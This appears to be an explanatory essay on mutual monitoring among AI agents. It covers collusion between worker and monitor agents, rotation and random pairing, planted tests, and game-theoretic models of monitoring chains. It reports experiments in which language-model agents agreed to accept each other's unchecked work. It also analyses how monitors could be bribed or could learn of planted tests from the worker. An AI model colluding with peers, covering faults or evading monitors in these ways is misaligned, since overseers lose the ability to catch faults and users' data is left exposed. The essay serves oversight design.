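# Mutual monitoring among AI agents: rotation, random pairing and the risk of collusion

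## What mutual monitoring is and what would count as collusion

In mutual monitoring, the AI agents that do the work also check each other's work. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to carry out long tasks, such as writing software or searching records. People use mutual monitoring when agents produce more than people can read. The risk, long familiar among human colleagues, is that those who check each other can also cover for each other. An old remedy is to keep changing who checks whom, either by rota or at random.

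Software development already needs mutual monitoring. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product in five months without writing any code by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally wait for a second person's approval. Three engineers ran the project at first and seven later. They were not required to review pull requests, and over time they handed almost all reviewing to agents. The agent that wrote a change checked it, asked other agents for reviews and revised the change until they all approved it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. The writer and the reviewer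 were the same underlying model with different tasks.

Suppose a team runs eleven AI agents, and one submits a change that works but lacks an access check, so any user can open any other user's records. The example comes from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), where a board of AI agents votes on code with hidden flaws of this kind, including passwords written into the code and money stored in a number format that rounds. A second agent has to approve the team's change. The worker is the agent whose work is being examined, and the monitor is the agent examining it. Over a week, every agent plays both roles.

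### Four ways to assign the monitors

The simplest assignment is a fixed pair. Whoever sets up the system decides once that agents A and B will check each other. Both agents have this information from the start and can predict that the pairing will continue. A fixed pair needs no further administration, and each monitor becomes familiar with its partner's code.

Under fixed rotation, the operator draws up a schedule in which C checks A this week, D checks A next week, and so on round the group. The agents can read the schedule in advance or work it out after one full cycle, so each can predict which agent will check it next and when it will check any other agent. They can predict the same things in a circle, where each agent checks the next and the last checks the first, an idea the economist Leonid Hurwicz examined.

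Random pairing removes that foreknowledge. The operator, or a program that the agents cannot influence, draws a monitor by lot for each check. If the draw comes after the worker has submitted its change, the worker cannot tailor the change to a particular monitor or arrange anything with it beforehand. A worker that learns the monitor's name before starting is effectively in a fixed pair for that job. The operator can also hide the worker's and monitor's names from each other, so that no agent ever finds out which monitor let its fault through. In the workflow that Lopopolo describes, the agent that writes a change also requests its reviews, and a lottery would have to take the choice of reviewer away from it.

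In cross-checking, several monitors examine the same work separately and the operator compares their reports. The scheme depends on no monitor seeing another's report before submitting its own. The operator may assign the monitors permanently or choose them at random, and the worker may or may not know who they are. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which describes how developers supervise coding agents, records one developer who had "multiple models from different providers" audit each other's work, because each model had its own blind spots. Another developer ran one review for security and data loss, one for gaps in the tests and one for overengineering. Dividing the work this way gives more focused advice, but it is a weaker form of cross-checking because reviewers who look for different things can hardly contradict each other. In full cross-checking, each added monitor must do a complete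 review.

### Four ways a fault gets through

Suppose the monitor approves the change with the missing access check. There are at least four possible reasons, and the approval may look the same in the log for all of them.

The two agents may have an open agreement. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran pairs of language-model agents that had to check each other's work. The rule was to accept work only after reading the partner's complete work log, which was always too long to send. One agent wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Cahyono followed 45 pairs after they had begun to approve each other's unchecked work, and nine of these had started with an explicit agreement of this sort. To make an agreement, agents need a way to communicate, and they need to know who their partner is while they can still talk. An operator can therefore make agreements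 harder by recording or restricting messages, by keeping the assignment secret until the work is submitted, and by rewarding the first agent to report the deal.

Tacit collusion needs no message. The monitor stays silent about the missing check because it expects the worker to stay silent when the roles are reversed, and each continues because the other has done the same. A ban on messages does not prevent this exchange of favours, which depends on the agents meeting again, recognising each other and remembering what happened. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws on a finding from the economics of cartels that collusion is easier among a small set of actors who interact repeatedly and can observe each other's behaviour. The remedies are therefore random pairing, hidden names, a larger group and less memory of past rounds.

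A monitor may also be lenient without expecting anything in return. It passes the fault to spare a peer or out of habit, and would do the same for an agent it will never meet again. Only one agent departs from the purpose of the check, so this is not strictly collusion, but the users' records are just as exposed. Reshuffling does little to help, because the worker's new monitor is probably just as lenient if it runs on the same model. The monitor itself has to be retrained or replaced. An overseer can find out which monitors need this by using planted tests, which are cases whose right answer the overseer already knows.

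The last possibility is shared error. The same gap in training that let the worker leave out the access check keeps the monitor from noticing the omission. The monitor isn't deliberately covering anything up, so a penalty for doing so won't help, and neither will drawing a new monitor from a pool of identical models. The operator needs a monitor that differs from the worker, such as another company's model, a test that runs the code, or a person.

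Trębacz and colleagues give some reason to take shared error seriously when the same model writes and reviews code. They found that 46% of their reviewer's comments on pull requests written wholly by Codex led to a code change, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. The reviewer also found a larger share of known faults in human-written code than in Codex's own. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how hard the two kinds of code are to verify, which is the explanation they suggest. The test set included only faults that people had already found, and the researchers judge the reviewer about equally useful on both kinds of code.

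Real cases are not always easy to classify. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies the checking game that Cahyono's experiment also builds on. Over ten rounds, two agents in a fixed pair each do a task and then judge the other's work. Because the complete log never arrives, the rule permits them only to reject. But after each round the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. The work is correct 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule is repeatedly told that it was wrong. Within a few rounds, both agents are accepting work they have not checked.

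Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but it is closer to leniency than to an exchange of favours, because each agent would score better by accepting even if its partner never stopped rejecting. One of Cahyono's results also suggests this. He stopped the reward and replaced one member of a colluding pair with a new agent. The new agent rejected everything, as the rule required, but the remaining member still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

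### A small game

The exchange of favours is the case in which rotation ought to matter most, and a simple game makes the reasoning exact. There are N agents. In each round every agent produces one piece of work with a fault in it and monitors one piece by another agent, whose fault it sees. The monitor either reports the fault or stays silent. A worker whose fault passes gains g, which might stand for the effort saved by cutting a corner or for credit on a task it did not really finish. A monitor that reports earns a reward r, and a silent monitor gives that reward up. For two agents that check each other, one round looks like this:

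| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gets r, B gets r | A gets g + r, B gets 0 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 0, B gets g + r | A gets g, B gets g |

If the two meet only once, A does better by reporting, whether or not B reports. It gets r instead of 0 when B reports, and g + r instead of g when B stays silent. The same holds for B, so both report. This is an equilibrium, meaning a combination of behaviours in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. When g is larger than r, both agents would prefer mutual silence, but they cannot reach it in a single round because each would gain r by reporting. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, and here the overseer wants the agents to remain unable to coordinate on silence.

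Repetition can sustain collusion because an agent can let its behaviour depend on the past. For instance, it can stay silent as long as its partner has stayed silent, and report in every round after the partner's first report. Against such a partner, an agent that reports gains r now but loses every later favour. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now. A payoff two rounds away counts δ², and so on, so one unit in every round from the next one onward is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

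The probability that the game continues can serve as δ. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates peer review with AI agents as both authors and reviewers, and its instructions give a 90% probability that the game continues after each round. The stream of future units is worth 9 when δ = 0.9 and 1 when δ = 0.5. If all the agents know which round is the last, the exchange should in theory break down. Silence in the final round brings no future return, so both agents report in that round whatever happened before. That removes the reason for silence in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

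Mutual reporting remains an equilibrium in the repeated game. The theory can therefore establish when silence can last, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given group of agents will end up silent.

When monitors are picked at random, A is less likely to be repaid for sparing another agent as the number of agents grows. In a fixed pair, the agent that A spares today is certain to monitor A in the next round. If a lottery picks A's monitor from the other N − 1 agents with equal chances, that probability falls to 1/(N − 1), or one in ten for the team of eleven.

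Two assumptions limit what the game can explain. It treats the agents as if they pursued their payoffs, which may be a fair approximation for agents that learn from rewards but does not cover a monitor that simply fails to see the fault. It also assumes that staying silent lowers a monitor's payoff. This did not hold in the setting of Luo and colleagues, where a verdict without the log earned 8.7 points on average if the agent accepted and 1.3 if it rejected. In the terms of the game, r was negative. Unchecked approval was the better choice in every round, so an exchange of favours is not needed to explain it. Anyone applying the theory to a real system should first check the sign of r.

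### From staff rotation to AI agents

Governments have long rotated officials for much the same reason. The United Nations Convention against Corruption asks member states to train people carefully for posts "especially vulnerable to corruption" and, where appropriate, to rotate them to other positions. Germany's federal directive of 2004, which appears in the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Rules on Integrity*, normally limits assignments to such posts to five years and requires an agency that extends one to put its reasons on file. A separate clause adds a kind of cross-checking by requiring several people or units to take part in operations or check them, with random checks as a substitute where that is impossible. Five years is still long enough for an official to form many private understandings. An operator of AI agents could rotate them much faster, by drawing new pairs for every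 check.

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, explains why rotating officials should reduce bribery. An official who will not see the same firm again cannot expect another bribe from it. The firm has less reason to trust a new official to return the favour and finds a new official's behaviour harder to predict. Abbink also gives reasons for doubt. Bribes had influenced the choice of Olympic venues, although the cities and the committee members had no further dealings after the vote, and in experiments people often return favours to anonymous strangers they meet only once. Rotation is also expensive, because officials must keep learning new jobs. Still, his laboratory experiment found markedly less bribery when pairs were re-matched at random in every round.

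For AI agents, the drawback of choosing monitors at random is that each new monitor needs the context of the work it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could read and run the whole code base caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change.

Idowu and colleagues applied the idea to AI in January 2026. They sort human measures against collusion into five groups (sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance) and look for a counterpart to each in multi-agent systems. Staff rotation falls under governance, where it is meant to stop regulators from gradually adopting the outlook of the industry they regulate, a problem closer to leniency than to a trade in favours. For AI systems, they propose rotating model versions, interaction partners and the set-up of the oversight, and periodically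 retraining agents or moving them between pools of tasks. They expect this to disrupt collusive equilibria and make it harder for agents to exploit a fixed form of oversight. The measures closest to random pairing are in their chapter on market design, where they suggest shuffling agents between groups at random and giving them changing pseudonyms.

Idowu and colleagues also propose overseer agents, which watch the messages and actions of the others and can slow them down, force random assignments or call in a person. An overseer has no stake in the work and never becomes a worker, so it doesn't need leniency in return. In that respect it is a more reliable monitor than a colleague. But they concede that working agents might corrupt the overseers, which would then need overseers of their own. Mutual monitoring is one attempt to avoid this endless chain of overseers, but it gives every monitor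 something to gain from a lenient colleague.

Among the difficulties they raise, two bear directly on rotation. The first is that AI identities are fluid. Sanctions depend on the offender remaining the same agent, but anyone with access to a model can copy it, alter it slightly or restart it with almost no effort. In their example, "Model A" is penalised and returns as "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters changed. Rotation has the same problem if the eleven agents are copies of one model, because replacing one with another changes the name on the schedule but not the disposition. Fluid identity can also help the overseer when favours depend on memory, since a restarted agent doesn't remember its earlier dealings. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memory when the reward stopped ended the mutual approval in every pair.

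The other difficulty is telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and an overseer that is too strict punishes agents for working well together. Two agents that quickly approve each other's small changes may be trading favours, or they may have learned that small changes from that source are nearly always sound. Agents with similar training will also reach the same verdicts without any coordination, and a detector could mistake this for collusion. Idowu and colleagues think an overseer needs a baseline for honest behaviour in each field of work, but point out that new applications of AI often have none.

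They acknowledge that their mapping is conceptual, and they ran no experiments on rotation or overseer agents. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a list of research the Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund, also treats the question as open. Collusion arises in populations of agents, and methods for overseeing a single agent may not scale to populations.

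## Theory: chains and circles of monitors

If every monitor needs a monitor, the chain never ends. The Roman poet Juvenal made this point about husbands who set guards over their wives, since someone would then have to guard the guards. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) noted that this would seem to rule out enforcement, because "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", but he thought that in practice the chain often ends early. Some guards, whom he called intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption. Voters can throw out officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Ambition may also be enough. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up through their supervisors, until higher officials broke the ring with a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

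Hurwicz also suggested closing the chain into a circle. One guard looks after the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. With AI agents, B would check A's work, C would check B's check, and A would check C's, so three agents would replace an endless chain of monitors. But he attached the condition that watching a guard must succeed in making that guard truthful. Whether it does is most of what an overseer wants to know, and the circle doesn't explain why any of the three would report what it finds.

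Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that a circle invites collusion, because each monitor has indirect power over its own monitor. Suppose B finds the missing access check in A's code. A checks C, and C checks B, so A can offer C a lenient report if C makes trouble for B. In a circle of eleven agents, the pressure would have to pass through nine others, which presumably weakens it, but the route never changes and every agent can work it out.

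### A chain with a new monitor at every link

To remove that power, Strulovici studies a straight chain in which every monitor is new, so no agent ever checks one that will later check it, even indirectly. This is the extreme form of rotation, and it prevents repeated favours between the same two agents. Strulovici asks whether monitors will keep checking honestly if neighbours in the chain can still bribe each other.

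The chain starts with an agent M₀, which may or may not commit an offence. The next agent, M₁, chooses whether to investigate at a cost c. If M₀ is guilty and M₁ investigates, M₁ finds the evidence with probability λ. M₁ then announces either that M₀ is guilty or that it found nothing. It can accuse M₀ without evidence, but this counts as wrongful even if M₀ is guilty. An announcement of "nothing" ends the game. After an accusation, M₂ has to find out whether M₁ had grounds for it, M₃ may have to do the same for M₂, and so on without limit. Each monitor Mₙ that accuses its predecessor receives a reward Rₙ, and the accused agent pays a penalty Pₙ₋₁.

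A monitor with real evidence against its predecessor has something to sell. If it speaks up, it earns Rₙ but risks a false accusation from the next monitor. Write αₙ₊₁ for the probability of that accusation, so the expected loss is αₙ₊₁·Pₙ. The guilty predecessor loses Pₙ₋₁. The two have no reason to strike a deal only if

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁·Pₙ.

Suppose the reward for reporting is 5, the monitor faces a 10% risk of a false accusation that would cost it 10, and the guilty agent's penalty is 8. Reporting is worth 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 to the monitor, and the monitor's silence is worth 8 to the guilty agent. Any bribe between 4 and 8 leaves both better off, and the evidence goes unreported.

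The overseer could respond with a reward above 9, but a reward that large also tempts a monitor to accuse without looking, so the overseer needs a large penalty for wrongful accusations. The next guilty monitor would pay up to the amount of that penalty to escape it, so the next reward must be even larger. Strulovici formalizes this escalation in a proof.

Let β be the probability that the next monitor investigates honestly. A monitor that makes a blind accusation pays the penalty if an honest successor catches it, which happens with probability λβ, or if the successor accuses it regardless of the evidence, which happens with probability at most 1 − β. Its total risk is therefore at most 1 − (1 − λ)β. Blind accusation must not be profitable, so Rₙ can be no larger than this risk times Pₙ. The bribe condition one link further on requires Pₙ to be no larger than Rₙ₊₁. Together these give

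Rₙ ≤ [1 − (1 − λ)β]·Rₙ₊₁.

The bracket is smaller than 1 whenever detection is imperfect and some honest checking goes on, so rewards have to rise from link to link. They cannot rise by ever smaller steps either. An honest investigation costs c, and a monitor will bear that cost only if a blind accusation carries a real risk of an honest check. Strulovici shows that β must be at least c/B, where B is the largest reward the overseer can pay. Each reward must then exceed the last by at least the factor

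G = 1 / [1 − (1 − λ)·c/B].

With a cost of 1, a ceiling of 10 and a detection chance of 0.5, the factor G is 1/0.95, or about 1.053. A reward that starts at 1 has to reach about 2.8 after 20 rounds and 7.8 after 40, and it passes the ceiling after 45. The bound is loose. A tighter version of the step that limits β gives a factor of 1.11 with the same numbers, and the reward then passes the ceiling after 22 rounds.

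Some monitor along the chain therefore stops checking. No honest check then follows the preceding monitor's report, so that monitor can report anything and avoid the effort of investigating. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to M₁. If rewards are bounded and detection is imperfect, no monitor in the chain investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium without bribes. If the overseer gives up on preventing bribes, the guilty pay to suppress every true discovery, and the remaining accusations are false.

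The theorem requires M₁ to foresee what would happen 45 accusations down the chain and to slacken now because of it. The chain itself need not occur, and nobody will ever see one that long. Experiments would have to show whether language models reason this way. The proof is better evidence about what incentives can guarantee than about what a particular group of agents will do.

### Bribes, honesty and evidence

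Strulovici's conclusion depends on assumptions that an operator may be able to make false. One is that neighbours can bribe each other. He treats the penalty as a fine for simplicity and allows it to be non-monetary, but the bribe must be something that one agent can give and the other values.

It is not obvious what an AI agent could offer its monitor as a bribe. An agent with a spending budget could use part of it for the monitor's benefit. Agents that share limited computing time could give up a turn, and a worker could do some of its monitor's next task. In the pairs that Cahyono studied, each agent judged the other's work in the same round, so each could offer to accept the other's work in return for having its own accepted. Any of these counts as a bribe only if the receiving agent pursues what is offered. A monitor rewarded in training only for accurate reports may have no use for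 extra computing time.

The proof weakens if only a fraction k of what the guilty agent gives up reaches the monitor. The first term on the right of the bribe condition then shrinks to k·Pₙ₋₁, so a smaller reward is enough. In the example above, the inequalities no longer require rewards to rise once k falls below about 0.95. This doesn't guarantee honest checking, but the proof no longer rules it out. Separate budgets, and a rule that agents cannot do each other's tasks, may therefore achieve more than they seem to.

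The spiral depends just as much on imperfect detection. If an investigation always exposes a false accusation, λ is 1, G is 1 and rewards can stay level. At λ = 0.99 the spiral remains in theory, but rewards would take about 2,300 rounds to grow from 1 to 10. Accusations about software are easier to settle, because a monitor that reports a missing access check can supply a test, which anyone can run, that opens another user's records. It is much harder to settle whether a plan is careless or a summary is misleading.

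The basic chain also differs from mutual monitoring because nobody investigates a monitor that reports nothing. Silence is the most worrying form of collusion among AI agents. Strulovici sketches an extension in which the next monitor also investigates monitors that report nothing. The impossibility result then holds only if the chance of detecting a false accusation and the chance of detecting a skipped check or hidden evidence add up to less than 1. It therefore does not apply to an overseer that can catch each kind of misconduct 60% of the time.

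There is some historical evidence that monitors need not be unusually honest to resist bribery. Guha (2012), in *Who Will Monitor the Monitors?*, analyses informal law enforcement at the medieval Champagne fairs and finds that it was robust to collusion and extortion. Monitors there competed for customers, and a collective body organised the punishment of any monitor caught colluding. A chain in which each agent deals only with its neighbours has neither feature.

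The remaining assumption is that no monitor has an ethical motive. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, leaves out bribery and finds that honest reporting can still fail if the evidence can run out. His example is a doping control with two blood samples. The laboratory that tests the last sample can report anything, because nothing is left to contradict it. Its report is therefore useless for judging the laboratory that tested the first sample, so that laboratory has no reason to be truthful either. More samples don't help, because even with a thousand, the laboratories can foresee that the supply would eventually run low, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier test, back to the first. Strulovici calls the result a paradox because the expected shortage removes the incentive to be truthful but never occurs, since nobody uses the samples.

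Reproducible evidence avoids this problem. A mathematical proof can be read any number of times, and Strulovici shows that suitable rewards can then make self-interested agents report truthfully. An agent earns more when later reports confirm its own, and the size of the reward depends on how surprising its report was. Most of what AI agents produce, such as code and complete logs, can also be examined repeatedly if the operator keeps it. An unrecorded telephone call, or the state of a server before an agent changed it, is more like a blood sample. Good record-keeping therefore supports every monitor's incentive to report truthfully, including monitors whose work is never re-examined.

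Honest agents help even when they are rare. Game theorists call an agent that always seeks and reports the truth a commitment type. If everyone expects such an agent to appear at some later point, its report provides a standard for judging all the agents before it. Strulovici notes that a small probability p of honesty may be enough, as long as the other agents' rewards and penalties are of the order of 1/p. With a 5% chance that the later agent is honest, the stakes would have to be roughly twenty times as large as if it were certain to be honest.

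But an honest agent disciplines the others only if they believe it is honest. If they think it is like the rest, they treat its reports as uninformative, and its honesty doesn't change their behavior. An operator that sends some finished cases to a careful human reader should therefore tell the agents, and should send cases often enough for them to learn that this is true.

Neither of Strulovici's papers settles the case closest to mutual monitoring, in which a fixed group of agents takes turns. Each agent would know privately what it had done in earlier rounds and would use that knowledge to interpret the others' reports. Strulovici expects shortages of evidence to have a similar effect in this case but leaves the question to later work.

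### Planted tests

It is hard to reward a monitor for accurate reports because the overseer usually doesn't know the right answer. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, solves this by creating cases in which the overseer does know. In his first example, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to count the till each night and compare it with the bills. If she pays a bonus for every mismatch, or for every clean till, Bob will report whichever earns the bonus without counting. A flat wage also gives him no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the till to know which report will earn his wage.

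Versions of this are common. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is known. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers handed them in with all the money.

Rahman's main example adds a worker, Friday, who knows about the test. Robinson monitors him. Working and monitoring each take 1 unit of effort. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson doesn't hear the instruction and has to find out what Friday did. He earns 1/μ for reporting work when Friday was told to work, 1/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking when Friday was told to shirk, and nothing if his report contradicts the instruction.

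For μ = 0.9 the two payments are 1.11 and 10. Robinson can check and tell the truth, or save himself the effort and guess:

| What Robinson does | Pay if Friday was told to work (90%) | Pay if Friday was told to shirk (10%) | Average pay | After the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Always reports "worked" | 1.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports "shirked" | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

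At these rates Robinson is indifferent between checking and guessing. If the owner raises both payments by a tenth, an honest check brings in 1.2 on average after costs and a guess brings in 1.1, so he strictly prefers to check. Friday's pay depends on Robinson's report, which gives Friday a reason to work when told to.

The less often the owner plants a case, the more it must pay the monitor for catching one. If it plants a case one time in a hundred, the payment must be at least 100, and for one in a thousand it must be 1,000. An overseer that can pay at most 10 has to plant about one case in ten, unless it can also fine the monitor for wrong answers. Planting also reduces output, since Friday produces nothing on the days when he is told to shirk. Rahman avoids this by testing something harmless, such as whether Friday has changed the colour of his socks. For software, an operator could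 place a known fault in a copy of the code that will never reach users.

This ends the regress because the overseer knows the answers to the planted cases and can judge the monitor's reports on them without another monitor. Rahman also proves a more general result. Suppose a monitor departs from its instructions but, whatever the workers do, the pattern of reports is the same as if it had obeyed. No test can catch this, but the overseer loses nothing because the reports reveal the workers' misconduct just as well. A language model that checks work in an unfamiliar way is therefore no cause for alarm if it catches the same faults. The result does not cover a monitor that recognises planted cases and checks only those. Robinson can't do that, because he has to check to learn whether Friday is shirking.

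Planted tests also affect whether r, the reward for reporting a fault in the small game described earlier, is positive or negative. A monitor that sees a fault and can't tell whether the overseer planted it gives up an expected reward by staying silent. If half of the faults it sees are planted and the reward for catching one is 10, it loses an expected 5 each time it stays silent. That may still be less than a future favour is worth, but the overseer can now set the amount.

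The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner has told him. Robinson then gives the answer the owner expects every time without checking, and his average gain rises from 1 to 2. Friday can stop working as well, because Robinson will report that Friday worked whenever the instruction was to work. The owner gets no output from either of them, even though Robinson's reports always match the instructions.

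Rahman calls this a notable weakness and gives several replies. Friday's message is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on his payoff and may be false. If Robinson ignores such messages, Friday has no reason to send them, and this too is an equilibrium. The owner can also change the payments so that Friday does at least as well by lying to Robinson as by telling him the truth. Free advice is then no longer credible, but such payments cannot stop Robinson from buying the information from Friday.

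Rahman argues that incentives proof against collusion are possible with a third person. He adds a second worker, Saturday, and the owner occasionally tells one of the two workers to shirk, but never both. If Robinson is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other. Payments among the three add up to zero, so they cannot agree on a story that extracts more money from the owner. Rahman refers to an earlier version of his paper for the conditions.

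In the restaurant example, a simpler repair is for Ann to take the money herself. Nobody else then has the secret, so Bob has nobody to buy it from. An operator of AI agents can do the same by inserting the fault after the worker has submitted its code. The worker then has nothing to reveal, even if it wants to collude with the monitor. But whoever prepares the tests still knows about the fault and could reveal it. Strulovici points out that Rahman's scheme requires an overseer who does not collude with the agents. If the operator has another AI agent plant the faults, that agent must not collude either.

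### When peers enforce their own rule

*Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) studies a group that monitors its members for its own purposes, rather than for an outsider as in the models so far. An example is a farm lobby that wants every farmer to contribute. Because each member would rather leave the effort to the others, the members agree on what everyone should do and then audit each other in a circle. In the first round, each member checks whether its neighbour did its part, and in every later round, whether its neighbour carried out the previous audit. The evidence is noisy, and a bad signal leads to punishment. The group chooses the probability that the audits continue after each round, and this probability plays the role of δ.

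Levine and Modica's model is a formal version of Hurwicz's circle, and it can be sustained at modest cost. Suppose an audit costs 1, the punishment is 10, and skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad sign by 0.5. If another round were certain, skipping would save 1 but add 5 in expected punishment. Auditing is therefore worthwhile as long as the next round has at least a one-in-five chance of taking place. Strulovici's chain collapsed with the same numbers. The circle survives because Levine and Modica rule out bribes between an auditor and the member it audits, and because auditors earn nothing extra for a finding of guilt, so they have no incentive to invent one.

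Levine and Modica argue that two members who repeatedly audit each other will collude to stop, so the group needs at least three. The whole group is tempted in a similar way. Once everyone has contributed, further audits are only a burden, and the members would gain by meeting to cancel them. If they expect such a meeting, they won't fear the audits in the first place. Discipline therefore lasts only if a new agreement is hard to reach. In the extreme case Levine and Modica imagine, the members smash their mobile phones after the first meeting so that they can't arrange another.

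The circle will enforce whatever rule the group has adopted, even a rule against telling the overseer about misconduct. Levine and Modica cite the police officers' unwritten code against reporting each other's misconduct. Frank Serpico, a New York officer who testified about corruption in 1971, said that honest officers could not act without fear of reprisal from colleagues. In the model, an officer who fails to take part in the reprisals risks punishment too, so peer monitoring is very effective at keeping misconduct hidden from the department.

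Reshuffling the auditors doesn't weaken such a rule. Levine and Modica prove that the matching procedure, whether a circle or a lottery, makes essentially no difference to what the group can enforce or the cost of enforcing it, as long as every audit is equally likely to be audited later and no pair keeps auditing each other. A larger group doesn't necessarily help the overseer either. When the benefit to each member is large enough and punishments are severe enough, peer discipline sustains full contributions in a group of any size, provided auditors can observe their neighbours as well in a big group as in a small one.

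This seriously limits how far an operator can prevent collusion by drawing monitors at random. Random assignment breaks up private understandings between two agents, but it does little against a rule that all eleven enforce, if an agent that reports a fault can expect harsh reviews from whichever agents it meets next, and a reviewer that is lenient towards it can expect the same. Such a rule is hard to sustain, because the agents have to agree on it, learn who has broken it and be able to hurt the offender. An operator can prevent them from learning who has broken it by keeping reports confidential. Restricting communication has mixed effects, since it makes a first agreement harder but also prevents the agents from calling off the punishments later.

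### Peers or specialists

The alternative to mutual monitoring is to assign monitoring to agents that do nothing else, like the overseer agents that Idowu and colleagues propose. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) compares the two arrangements in a repeated game where producers choose how much effort to put into work that benefits everyone. If a producer shirks when there are no specialists, all the others withdraw their effort. A specialist enforcer can instead punish the shirker directly, though doing so lowers its own payoff.

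The enforcer also needs a reason to act, so the regress arises again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky end it by having the producers discipline the enforcer. The enforcer benefits from their effort, and they all stop working permanently if it fails to punish a shirker. Enforcers can also form a hierarchy in which each level punishes the one below and the producers discipline the top level in the same way.

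Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the best system relies on enforcers alone to punish a shirker when enforcers are effective, meaning that each unit of effort they exert harms the shirker by at least one unit. The enforcer punishes once, and everybody returns to work in the next round. If the other producers also withheld effort, the shirker would suffer more, but so would the enforcer, whose willingness to punish depends on the benefits still to come. When enforcers are less effective, the best system combines their punishment with withheld effort by the other producers.

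Specialists produce nothing, so the group loses their output. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the discount factor is 0.1 and effort x gives every other member a benefit of 100√x. For a group of three, the paper's formulas imply that three producers without an enforcer can sustain an effort of 400 each. If one of them becomes an enforcer, the other two can sustain about 494 each, but total benefits minus total effort fall from 10,800 to about 7,900 because the group has lost one of its three producers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that an enforcer supports more effort per producer when the group is large, the members are patient or punishment is effective. Groups of AI agents that one monitor can watch at the same time may well be large.

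Their result depends on workers and enforcers being separate agents. They say that the best arrangements would be more complicated if every agent could both work and punish, as in mutual monitoring. The result also depends on enforcers having a stake in the work, and an AI monitor has none unless its operator ties its reward to the group's results. That would be risky, because a monitor that gains from finished work may be reluctant to delay it.

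Another reason to prefer specialists is that they make cooperation less vulnerable to mistakes. When peers respond to one agent's lapse by withdrawing effort, and others respond to them in the same way, a single error can spread through the whole group. With a specialist enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a producer errs and the enforcer then errs too. If each kind of error has a probability of 1%, the chance of triggering a collapse falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The second figure assumes that the two errors are independent, which is doubtful when the producer and the enforcer run on the same model.

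## Theory: how rotation and random pairing change the exchange of favours

Agents that check each other can trade favours by letting each other's faults pass. Rotation and random pairing make it less likely that a monitor will meet the agent it has spared while the return favour is still worth waiting for. The small game described earlier can show how much rotation is enough to discourage this trade. Each check has one worker and one monitor, and the roles change from check to check. A worker gains g when its fault passes, and a monitor earns r when it reports a fault. The illustrative values here are g = 3 and r = 1.

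### How long a favour can wait

In a fixed pair, A and B take turns. If A stays silent about B's fault, it gives up r now, and B's silence brings it g one round later. If A reports, B reports A from then on, and the favours end. The same trade-off repeats every two rounds, so silence pays if

δg ≥ r.

With the illustrative numbers this means δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.9, A gives up 1 for a favour worth 2.7.

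Under a fixed rotation of N agents, where N is even, each agent needs N − 1 rounds to meet all the others. The schedule then starts again with the roles reversed. A favour comes back after N − 1 rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes

δᴺ⁻¹·g ≥ r.

At δ = 0.9, the returned favour is worth 0.9⁹ × 3 = 1.16 in a group of ten, which is just enough to keep A from reporting. In a group of twelve it is worth 0.9¹¹ × 3 = 0.94, so A does better by reporting.

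Under random pairing, a lottery forms new pairs in every round and a coin toss decides which of the two is the monitor. Suppose A reports B, and only B retaliates. In any later round A meets B with probability 1/(N − 1). Half the time A is then the worker and loses g, and half the time it is the monitor and collects r, so each meeting costs it (g − r)/2 on average. Adding up all future rounds, silence pays if

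r ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (g − r)/[2(N − 1)].

With g = 3 and r = 1 this simplifies to δ ≥ (N − 1)/N. At δ = 0.9, silence can last in groups of up to ten.

| Number of agents | Lowest δ for silence: fixed rotation | Lowest δ: random pairing, only the reported agent retaliates | Lowest δ: random pairing, everyone retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.500 |
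| 20 | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
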